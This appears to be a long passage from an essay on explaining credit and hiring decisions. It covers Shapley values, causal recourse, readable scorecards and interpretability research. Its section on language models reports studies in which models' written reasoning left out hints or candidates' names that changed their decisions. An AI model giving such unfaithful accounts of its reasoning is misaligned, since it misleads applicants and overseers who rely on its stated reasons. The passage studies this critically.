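Suppose somebody wants to know how the model responds when feature j moves by up to some amount δ from the applicant's value. There are two possible answers, g⁰ and g¹. For example, the score might rise with the feature or fall with it. The person sees only the attributions and has to choose. Call the chance of correctly choosing g⁰ the specificity and the chance of correctly choosing g¹ the sensitivity, each measured on the model where the person does worst. The theorem states that, for any way of choosing,

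specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the attributions guarantees anything better.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that part of the baseline population lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that follow g⁰ or g¹ near her and are made up of straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this second assumption, but formulas that only add up weighted features do not.

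The proof depends on how the model scores other people. Suppose a lender scores people on debt alone and has two candidate models, both of which give 20 points to an applicant who owes 10,000 euros. Near that amount, each extra thousand euros of debt lowers the score by four points in model A and raises it by four in model B. The developer can adjust how each model scores very different debts until the average over all applicants is 28 in both. Because debt is the only feature, its contribution must be the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average, 20 − 28 = −8. The attribution is therefore the same in both models, even though paying off a little debt would raise her score under A and lower it under B.

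The theorem doesn't show that Shapley values divide the score wrongly. If US law only requires identifying where an applicant fell furthest behind a comparison group, Shapley values can do that. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it also doesn't show that guesses based on Shapley values usually fail. Bilodeau and colleagues do have an average-case result for one very simple family of single-feature models. With suitable baselines, the attribution has the opposite sign to the model's slope in between a quarter and half of cases.

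Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and, in a second task, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and the model's plain slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

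A lender can easily get around the theorem by running the model with changed inputs. For models whose output can't change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten features for sensitivity. The check would never raise a false alarm, and it would catch over 90 percent of the cases where a 5 percent change in a feature moves the output by more than 1 percent. The applicant can't run this check. If lawmakers want her to know whether a change would help, they should require the lender to test that change, because she can't safely infer the answer from an attribution.

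### How simple the model has to be

The theorem as stated doesn't cover decision trees, whose output changes in steps rather than along sloping lines. This gap is significant because *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that collections of trees usually outperform neural networks at credit scoring. The 2025 paper by Günther and colleagues fills part of this gap.

The test is the one already applied to counterfactuals, whether the explanation narrows down how the model might behave on other people. Formally, the models that fit both her output and her explanation must be worse, as a group, at fitting random labels on other data than the models that fit her output alone. (The technical name for this measure is Rademacher complexity.)

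By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees if their depth has a fixed limit and the reader knows that limit, but not if they can be arbitrarily deep. The difficulty is that the applicant gets only one contribution per feature, while the number of unknown averages behind those contributions grows much faster, from seven with three features to more than a million with twenty.

SHAP can be uninformative even about models that add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions are deep trees. SHAP calculates each feature's contribution to such a model exactly, so our applicant would learn how many points a debt of 10 took off her score compared with the average, but nothing about a debt of 9.

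The developer can remedy this by disclosing how simple the model is, or by adding a guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly for people similar to the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that the second remedy works for explanations that report the model's slope, provided there is a limit on how steep the model can be, but they don't prove it for SHAP. They find it "hard to imagine" that feature attributions in their current form could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. Courts have barely interpreted that law, but the judgement is reasonable, because without any guarantee a person may learn nothing from an attribution about how the system treats other people or would treat her next year.

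### Tests on lending models

The largest test of these tools on consumer credit is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), by FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford. The researchers used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained two simple models on 44 features and two complex models (a large neural network and a collection of decision trees) on 652 features. They then picked 3,000 people to whom the tree model gave more than a 10 percent chance of default, and treated them as if they had been refused credit.

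The researchers asked five companies that sell explanation tools to name four features behind each refusal, and ran four free tools themselves to do the same. Nobody knew the true answers, so the researchers compared the tools with each other and with four features chosen at random. In one test, they looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused person on the four named features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should have refused that applicant too. In the other test, they changed the four features, in a favourable direction where possible, and checked whether the model would now approve the person.

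| How the four features were chosen | Complex models: lookalikes accepted | Complex models: approved after the change | Logistic regression: lookalikes accepted | Logistic regression: approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, features that raised the predicted risk most | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For the complex models, the features SHAP identified separated refused applicants from accepted ones very well, while those LIME identified were only slightly better than random ones. LIME did much better for logistic regression, one of the simple models. Blattner and colleagues suggest this may be because LIME, like logistic regression, fits a formula that adds up weighted features.

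How a lender uses SHAP also matters. Two of the tools ranked features by the size of their contribution and ignored its direction, and they did worse on the complex models. A likely reason is that their lists can include features that counted in the applicant's favour.

These results don't necessarily contradict the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, in which SHAP was hardly better than guessing, because the two groups tested different things. FinRegLab changed only the four features that each tool ranked highest, all at once, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues asked about one feature at a time, however minor. A tool can also score well on the lookalike test by picking features that merely tend to go with the real causes of refusal. In the second test, changing even the best tool's features got only 15 percent of refused applicants approved, although some of the others were probably too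 far from approval for changes to any four features to help.

The study has other limits. Its models were less refined than a real lender's, and the credit bureau hid the meaning of some features, so the researchers couldn't test the wording that applicants would receive. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) also rates SHAP far above LIME for faithfulness, but I would still give the study more weight. The paper's ratings are the authors' judgements of the literature, revised from a first draft by ChatGPT, and not new measurements.

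Newer tests have mostly measured stability, meaning whether an explanation stays roughly the same after a small change in the data. On German credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP for models built from decision trees. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both unstable for a neural network trained on home-equity credit data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, rounding numbers into bands changed SHAP's contributions more than LIME's. Stability seems to depend on the model and the kind of change, so a regulator couldn't simply approve one tool for all lenders.

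FinRegLab also tested recourse by asking companies for changes that would get each refused person approved within a year. For logistic regression, the companies suggested eight changes on average, which would have worked for 80 percent of people. For the large neural network, they suggested 137 on average, which would have worked for only 27 percent. Many of the suggested changes were larger than any the researchers saw people make in a year.

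Most of the features in these plans were not ones the same companies had given as reasons for refusal. For the complex models, the two lists typically shared one feature, and for more than a third of people they shared none. Blattner and colleagues conclude that predicting how a change in someone's behaviour would affect the decision probably requires knowing how the features cause one another, which can't be learned from the data alone.

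## Causal models of the applicant's circumstances

To predict what will happen if our applicant earns more, the lender needs to know how its formula treats income and what else in her life changes when her income does. Counterfactuals and attributions describe only the formula. To represent how her circumstances affect one another, the lender can use a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved term for everything the model leaves out. A causal graph shows the same structure without the equations, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

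Suppose half of any extra income goes to repaying debt. In thousands of euros, the equations are:

income = U₁

debt = U₂ − 0.5 × income

U₁ and U₂ stand for her unobserved circumstances, such as her qualifications and past borrowing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard three-step method for computing a counterfactual from these equations.

1. Infer her unobserved circumstances. Her income is 30, so U₁ is 30. Her debt is 10, so U₂ is 10 + 15 = 25.
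2. Impose the change. Replace the first equation with income = 35 and leave the second alone.
3. Recompute what follows. Her debt becomes 25 − 17.5 = 7.5, so she scores 70 − 30 = 40, and the lender approves her.

An extra 5 of income over the past year would therefore have been enough. The ordinary counterfactual demanded 10, because it kept her debt at 10. (As advice for the future, this has a catch. The repayments take a year, and by then she will have the 20 points for her payment record anyway, unless she misses another payment. A causal model for giving advice has to include time.)

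Side effects can also hurt her, as when she sold her car to repay 5 of debt, lost 3 of income and scored only 34. The two equations above would not have predicted this, because in them income affects debt but not the reverse, and they have no variable for the car.

So the ordinary counterfactual asks too much of her when the side effects help, and too little when they hurt.

### Searching for actions

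Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed that lenders look for the easiest action that would bring approval, instead of the successful application most similar to the applicant's own. A program puts each possible action through the three steps and keeps the easiest one that works. They proved that following an ordinary counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes don't affect any others.

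Karimi and colleagues tested the idea on German credit data with four features: sex, age, loan amount and repayment period. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary search advised waiting six years. The causal search advised waiting one year and borrowing 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 refused people, the ordinary advice required changes that were on average 39 percent larger, relative to each feature's range, when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent larger when it was a decision tree. Nobody actually followed the advice. The researchers also estimated the causal equations from the data and then treated them as true, so the figures show how much causal knowledge would help if a lender had it.

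### A better score or a better borrower

An action can raise someone's score without making her more likely to repay. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a higher score "acceptance" and a higher chance of repayment "improvement". Their method recommends only actions likely to bring improvement, so it needs a causal model that includes repayment as well as the features.

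In one of their simulations, an employer's model predicts whether programmers are skilled enough for a senior job from their degree, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Activity is a sign of skill but doesn't produce it. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse aimed only at acceptance produced advice to polish GitHub profiles. Everyone who followed this advice was accepted, but practically nobody became more skilled. The improvement method produced advice to get a degree or more experience, and at least 93 percent of those who followed it ended up qualified. This advice was also far more burdensome, typically rated 5 to 11 on the study's scale, whereas most of the profile-polishing advice was rated below 0.3.

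König and colleagues argue that lenders and applicants both gain from advice that leads to real improvement. A lender that guarantees approval for an action that doesn't make applicants more likely to repay has committed itself to misjudging them. Without a guarantee, the advice may stop working when the lender retrains its model. After retraining on the same programmer data, 76 percent of the counterfactual advice still worked, compared with at least 93 percent of the improvement advice. But in a simulation of Covid screening, advice to suppress symptoms still worked after retraining almost every time, and more reliably than the improvement advice did.

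They also derive a guarantee of acceptance. If an action gives a person a probability γ of really improving, and the decider's model still predicts accurately after such actions, then with a pass mark of t

probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

For example, a 95 percent chance of improvement and a pass mark of 0.5 give at least a 90 percent chance of acceptance.

This method could leave our applicant worse off. Suppose again that illness both caused her missed payment and makes her a riskier borrower. A lender using the method wouldn't tell her that waiting six months would get her the loan, and might instead suggest work that her illness allows. That may be good advice, and it might save her from a loan she can't repay. But the lender chose to reward twelve months without a missed payment, and it would be hiding the easiest way to satisfy its own rule.

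### Causal Shapley values

Researchers have also added causal models to feature attributions. Our applicant scores 50 points less than the average applicant, whose income is 42 and whose debt is 8. Suppose the equation for debt holds for all applicants. If we set the average applicant's income to 30, his debt rises to 14, and our applicant's debt of 10 looks low by comparison.

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | Causal | Asymmetric |
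|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −24 | −36 | −48 |
| Debt | −8 | **+4** | **+16** |
| Months since last missed payment | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| Total | −50 | −50 | −50 |

If we change income first, the score drops by 24 directly and by another 24 through the higher debt. Setting the debt to her actual 10 then raises the score by 16. If we change debt first, the score drops by 8, and changing income then lowers it by another 24. Causal Shapley values (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) average each feature's effect over both orders. They also separate direct effects from indirect ones, so income's average effect of −36 consists of −24 directly and −12 through debt.

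Asymmetric Shapley values use only orders in which causes come before their effects, and so give up the symmetry axiom. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, applied them to a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know that sex had the largest asymmetric value, though its ordinary Shapley value was fairly small. Its asymmetric value was larger because sex comes before marital status, occupation and working hours and helps to predict them.

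The same flexibility is dangerous in a credit notice. All three columns describe the same formula, under which she loses four points for every thousand euros of debt. Yet in the causal column her debt counts in her favour, so a lender using that column could leave debt off her list of reasons. Her debt's causal contribution is −8 + 24 × the share of extra income that goes to repayment, so the lender can make it positive just by assuming that the share is more than a third.

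### Where the graph would come from

A lender can't tell from its records alone which graph is right. If people with higher incomes tend to owe less, income may be paying off debt, or debt may be holding down income, for example because repayments leave no money for training. If only the second is true, raising our applicant's income to 35 leaves her debt at 10, and she scores 30 instead of 40. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar mortgage example, in which either savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action that works under each graph fails under the other. The *shapr* package (2025), which computes causal and asymmetric Shapley values, doesn't remove this difficulty, because the user must supply the causal order.

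Experiments could settle which way a causal arrow points, but not what would happen to one person. Suppose a trial gives randomly chosen borrowers a raise, and half of them reduce their debts, as do half of those who got no raise. The raise may have affected nobody, or it may have led some people to pay off debt and equally many others to borrow more. The trial's results would be the same either way, but the advice to an individual should differ. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, use a more technical example of this kind to prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee that it will work without knowing the true causal equations, whatever data they have.

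People also differ in how they respond. Pearl's first step infers the applicant's U₂ from her data but assumes the 0.5. If she would spend the whole raise on a better flat, she would score 30. The lender could ask about her plans, but that would create the conflict with privacy that Barocas and colleagues described.

### Advice under uncertainty

One reply is that useful advice doesn't require exact equations. If the lender knows only that between a quarter and a half of extra income goes to debt, the raise she needs is between 5 and about 6.7, and it can recommend 6.7. Karimi and von Kügelgen's paper mentions such bounds but leaves them to future work. It develops a probabilistic method instead, which considers many possible equations and recommends an action only if

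average predicted output ≥ pass mark + γ × standard deviation of the output

A larger γ makes the advice safer but usually requires the applicant to change more. In a partly simulated loan dataset with seven variables, advice based on a single best estimate of the equations worked for only 19 or 41 percent of people, depending on the type of estimate, when the lender used a simple logistic regression. The probabilistic method worked for all of them but required slightly larger changes. Its advantage was much smaller when the lender used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), because the single estimates worked for 94 and 92 percent. The method was given the correct causal graph in every case.

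Li and colleagues drop that last assumption. They start from a set of graphs that fit the data equally well and look for an action that works under all of them, or under a chosen share. In our example, an income of 40 passes whichever way the arrow between income and debt points, so the ordinary counterfactual is the safe choice. But sometimes no permitted action works under every graph. In a loan simulation with eight candidate graphs, where people couldn't add to their savings directly, requiring an action to work under all eight produced advice for 19 of 1,000 applicants. Accepting actions that worked under half the graphs raised this to 202.

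Relaxing the requirement can also produce more advice but fewer successes. In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 people, 341 people received advice under the strict method, and the advice worked for 251 of them. When an action had to work under only 80 percent of the graphs, 436 people received advice, but it worked for only 184.

### What a regulator could check

All 436 of those recommendations passed a fresh check against the estimated models. A regulator who repeated the lender's calculations would therefore have approved them all, even though more than half failed. Li and colleagues could count the failures only because they had written the true equations themselves. With a real lender, a regulator could look at what later happened to the people who followed the advice. But those people may differ from the ones who didn't follow it, and the results would come too late to help the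 first applicants.

This is a strong reason for the law not to require a causal model of the applicant's life. Honest lenders couldn't be sure they were complying, and dishonest ones could choose a convenient graph, as in the vanishing debt example. But anyone with access to the decision model can check an ordinary counterfactual by running that model once.

Existing laws mostly don't require such a model. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied, and when it suggests explaining what would have led to a different result, it refers to changes in the person's *data*. US lenders must name factors they actually considered. Germany requires a statement of how informative a score is, which is a claim about the world, but a statistical one that a regulator can compare with repayment records. Researchers on Shapley values also disagree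 about whether to explain the algorithm alone or to model the world behind its inputs. Heskes and colleagues cite Janzing and colleagues, who hold that an explanation of the *algorithm* should treat its inputs as separate from the real-world features. Causal Shapley values then reduce to the ordinary ones.

The purposes of these laws go beyond their wording. The US Senate report expressed the hope that refused applicants would improve their credit status, and whether they can depends on how income, debt and illness affect one another. The causal model matters much less for contesting a decision. If the lender has the wrong date for our applicant's missed payment, equations about her income and debt will not reveal the error.

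Leaving causal models out of the law doesn't make advice free of causal assumptions, since anyone who follows an ordinary counterfactual is assuming that her other features will stay the same. A lender could at least state this assumption and give the applicant what she needs to replace it:

> You would have qualified with an income of 40 thousand euros and the same debt and payment record. If earning more or repaying debt would change your other figures, you can work out the effect on your score by adding 2 points for each thousand euros of income and subtracting 4 for each thousand euros of debt.

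Unlike the lender, she knows about the car. With these weights, she can work out for herself that selling it would leave her at 34. For a more complicated model, she would need a simulator like Credit Karma's.

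## Accounts of the system's own mechanism

The applicant can do these sums because the lender's whole rule fits in one sentence. She can derive every counterfactual from that sentence, including combinations that no letter would list. If the lender also tells her the averages of a comparison group, she can derive her attributions. She can also see what the lender ignores, such as her savings.

Some lenders could print the rule they use, but researchers have to reconstruct a neural network's rule from its internal workings, and so far they have done this only in part.

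### Models that people can read

Lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points as the toy formula does. Another readable form is the rule list, a chain of if-then statements. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, though they look handwritten.

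An additive model is a more flexible scorecard:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(months)

Each f can be any curve, and the lender can print it as a graph. In the toy formula, the first two are straight lines and the third is a step. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from thousands of tiny decision trees that each use one feature. It can also include terms for pairs of features, like the earlier example's 12-point penalty for combining a low income with a high debt.

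A rule can be readable and still not make sense. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes an additive model of loans from the American platform Lending Club. The model's term combining income and loan size implied that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. Adding terms that combine two variables improved the model's performance by at most 0.4 percent, so the lender could have left them out.

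Lenders can also impose monotonic constraints, which stop a model from ever lowering the score when, say, income rises. This lets the lender promise the applicant that earning more won't count against her. A model that meets such a constraint can still be unreadable, though, because it may contain hundreds of decision trees.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. If a post-hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90 percent of people, it is wrong for the other 10 percent, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

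An explanation can also predict a model's output well while citing the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

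This argument is strongest against approximations such as LIME. It doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which come from the real model. Rudin objects to those because what counts as the smallest change differs from person to person, and because a black box is hard to combine with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for example, doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and some judges may not know this. Suppose a loan officer learns that our applicant missed her payment because of an illness that is now over. If he has the formula, he can see that the missed payment cut her score by 20 points and decide whether to add them back, but with a black box he doesn't know how much to adjust her score.

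Long, hidden calculations are also prone to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of data about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of these items, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less well, at least for data in tables with meaningful features. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO published about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines and invited researchers to submit explainable models. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that Rudin helped to write, an additive model that won a FICO award. It was 73.8 percent accurate, compared with 73.1 percent for the best neural network tested and 73.2 percent for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

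A larger comparison seems to favour opaque models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. TabPFN-3, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on many other tables, performed best.

The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

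| Data | Best readable model | AUC | Best opaque model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit (Chen and colleagues) | Additive model | 0.806 | XGBoost, neural network | 0.800 |
| Lending Club loans (*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*) | Explainable boosting machine | 0.674 | XGBoost | 0.669 |
| 14 datasets, average (Baesens and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.715 | TabPFN-3 | 0.764 |

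In the first two tests the readable model did at least as well, though the Lending Club researchers made little effort to optimize XGBoost. In the third, it was clearly worse. Given 100 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, TabPFN-3 would rank about 76 correctly and logistic regression about 71. But Baesens and colleagues didn't test an additive model with curves, so the gap may be due more to logistic regression's use of straight lines than to its readability.

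The FICO data support this reading. Logistic regression was 69.9 percent accurate on the original features and 73.1 percent accurate after the researchers divided each feature into bands. Outside credit, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with a pretrained network of the same general type as TabPFN-3. Their AUCs were 0.843 and 0.844. I think a good additive model would close much of the gap on credit data too, but a test on heart disease can't establish that.

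Very short rules can lose more information about risk than their accuracy suggests. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an IBM entry to the FICO challenge made up of just two rules with three conditions each. It was 72 percent accurate, compared with about 74 percent for the best models of any kind. But such rules only sort people into good and bad risks. When Chen and colleagues tested the same method, its AUC was just 0.621, so a lender couldn't use it to set different interest rates for different borrowers.

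Monotonic constraints usually reduce a model's predictive performance only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, added them to three kinds of tree-based model on five public datasets. AUC fell by at most about 0.2 percent on the two largest datasets. The biggest drop was 2.9 percent, on data about Polish companies where Koklev had constrained 41 of the 64 features.

Some researchers combine a scorecard with an opaque correction. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, matched XGBoost this way on Taiwanese credit card data. By their measure, however, the scorecard accounted for at least 90 percent of the result for only 6 percent of borrowers.

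Another test of the method used a survey from four East African countries to predict who had a bank account. The opaque part mattered more often for rural people than for urban people, by 18 percentage points, and more often for people with little schooling than for those with more, by 32 points. Part of these gaps may come from the measure, which tends to count a result as opaque when the scorecard predicts a low probability. Still, a lender with a hybrid model could give good explanations to some groups and poor ones to others.

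Accuracy matters to applicants as well as lenders. If a less accurate model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, a clear explanation of the model's rule does little to make up for the refusal. Rudin would therefore ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well.

### Secrets, gaming and unreadable features

A lender that publishes its rule for applicants also reveals it to competitors. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the FICO competition entry, concedes that a fully readable model is usually undesirable from a business perspective. Rudin agrees that this conflict exists, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then make public. That might suit courts and hospitals better than banks. But a lender can use a readable model without publishing it.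 It can show the whole rule to a regulator and tell each applicant only her own points, though applicants who compared letters could still work out a simple rule.

Lenders may also worry that people will satisfy a published rule without becoming better borrowers. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, because improving a credit score should mean improving one's creditworthiness. This standard is hard to meet because some useful predictors, like our applicant's missed payment in the illness example, are only side effects of what makes someone a risk. A lender that dropped every such feature would predict less well. But keeping the rule secret protects the lender only partly, because any useful advice tells people which figures to change.

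A readable rule may use unreadable features, and I find this objection the hardest to answer. *TED* (2018) calls IBM's two rules the winning entry, but reports that one of them requires an "external risk estimate" of at least 70. That estimate is itself a risk score from another source, and the rule doesn't show how it was calculated.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a network at the financial company Revolut that turns a customer's raw banking history into a list of numbers. A simple linear model that uses those numbers as features performs strongly on tasks such as credit scoring. Revolut could satisfy a law that required only a simple formula by printing that linear model in full, but a customer would learn nothing from "minus 0.8 times number 212". *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that adding features of this kind improved AUC for credit default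 by 1.25 percent, about three times the gain from a typical new model, and that the developers deployed them to more than 100 million users.

### Testing a claim about a neural network

A neural network passes its input through layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it calculates along the way are called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the activations represent and how they produce the output. An activation that rises with an applicant's debt might have no effect on the output, so researchers change the activation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

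Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small network that gives everyone the same score as before. A researcher claims that one activation holds the combined points for income and debt, and that the network adds the 20 points for the payment record later. To test this, she runs the network on a man with an income of 34, a debt of 10 and 15 months since his last missed payment. He scores 68 − 40 + 20 = 48. She then runs it on our applicant, but replaces that activation with its value from the man's run.

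If the claim is right, the man's activation is 68 − 40 = 28. Our applicant has no points for her payment record, so the network should now give her 28. If it gives her 48 instead, the claim is wrong. The activation might really hold the points for income and payment record, which are 68 + 20 = 88 for the man, and the network might then subtract 40 for her debt. Nobody could have discovered this by submitting altered applications, because both versions of the network give every applicant the same score.

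Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts turned this kind of test into a general standard in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down a simple causal model and matches each of its internal variables to some part of the network. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if every swap has the same effect in both:

N(a, with Z taken from b) = H(a, with V taken from b), for all inputs a and b

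N is the network's output, H is the simple model's output, and Z is the part of the network that supposedly plays the role of variable V. In practice, researchers test many pairs of inputs and report how often the two sides agree. This test of faithfulness is much stricter than matching outputs, because the explanation also has to be right about the steps in between.

The standard has worked on small tasks. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model with seven billion parameters as it judged whether an amount of money was between two limits. They found evidence that it used two internal yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

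But the result depends on how freely researchers may map an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, a complicated enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They even got perfect agreement from networks with random parameters, which couldn't do the task. A regulator who accepted causal abstraction as proof would have to limit the mappings companies may use.

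### How much of a network anyone has explained

Explanations of large networks are still very incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers, and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace covered only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse. The method also replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations partly applies. However, the researchers checked their main conclusions by altering activations in the original model.

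OpenAI researchers tried to build networks that are easier to understand from the start. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models in which most connection weights are zero and isolated the few parts needed for some simple tasks. They could explain those parts in detail, but such models need far more computing power to train and run than ordinary ones of similar ability.

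Our applicant could do very little with an account of this kind. Goethals and colleagues note that internal methods require deep technical expertise, are hard to transfer between types of model, and may not produce anything the people concerned can interpret. She would need somebody to translate the account into words, and she couldn't check the translation.

A regulator with access to the network could test a specific claim, such as "this model doesn't use the applicant's sex", by looking for activations that represent sex, changing them and seeing whether any decisions change. If any do, the claim is false. The claim may still be false if none do, because the network might also represent sex somewhere else.

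### Language models that give their own reasons

A company can also ask a language model to screen applicants and explain each decision. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what determined the decision, even though it reads like an account of the process.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) did this with hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned it 39 percent of the time.

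In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar test on hiring. They gave language models real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple prompt, this instruction kept the bias close to zero. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

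The written reasons didn't reveal this. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no justification that mentioned race or sex. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which developers had trained to reason before answering. Changing only the name reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning didn't mention race or sex for any of them.

So for those 63 résumés, a simple counterfactual test found a cause that the stated reasons left out. In the terms of US credit law, a lender that copied such reasons into its notices would have no grounds for calling them the actual reasons.

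Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. When the prompt included the description of Meta's culture, three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a later study of hiring bias, therefore ran its tests both with and without a request for a short explanation.

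All the commercial models in these 2025 studies now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date. Karvonen and Marks also suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Résumé screening is different, because a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision. The same is probably true of many decisions about loans and benefits.

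### Changing the model instead of reading its reasons

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from the inside. They gave models two sets of texts that differed in the race or sex of the person described, and calculated the average activations for each set. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, that tracks race or sex. While a model reads a résumé, their program replaces each set of activations v with

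v′ = v − (v·u − m) u

Here v·u measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, v·u becomes 1 for every candidate, and the rest of the activations stay the same.

In the tests with realistic details, this reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. One model, Mistral Small, had favoured Black candidates by 11 points before the change. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, most of whose students are Black. Removing names from applications wouldn't have removed that clue. General test scores usually fell only slightly, by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for the worst affected.

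Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of commercial models but could edit only models whose internals were open to them, so they didn't show that the same model gave misleading reasons and then improved after being edited. The experiment does show that partial knowledge of a mechanism can be enough to fix a fault, even if it is far from enough to explain a decision to the person concerned.

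### Letting a readable rule decide

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that Rudin's advice comes from a time when organisations could choose between a readable model and a black box, and that a decision tree cannot replace a language model. The objection holds for reading documents, but a decision often has a separate step after the reading. Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts, and using a Bayesian network (a readable diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them) to reach the conclusion. Experts would write the network in advance, and people could challenge any part of it. Leonelli admits that reliably turning free text into the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

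The toy formula could produce the decision about our applicant, with a language model reading her bank statements and reporting the three figures the formula needs. The language model could still misread a date, perhaps for reasons nobody could explain. But she wouldn't need to know those reasons, because she could compare the three figures with her own records if the lender showed them to her.

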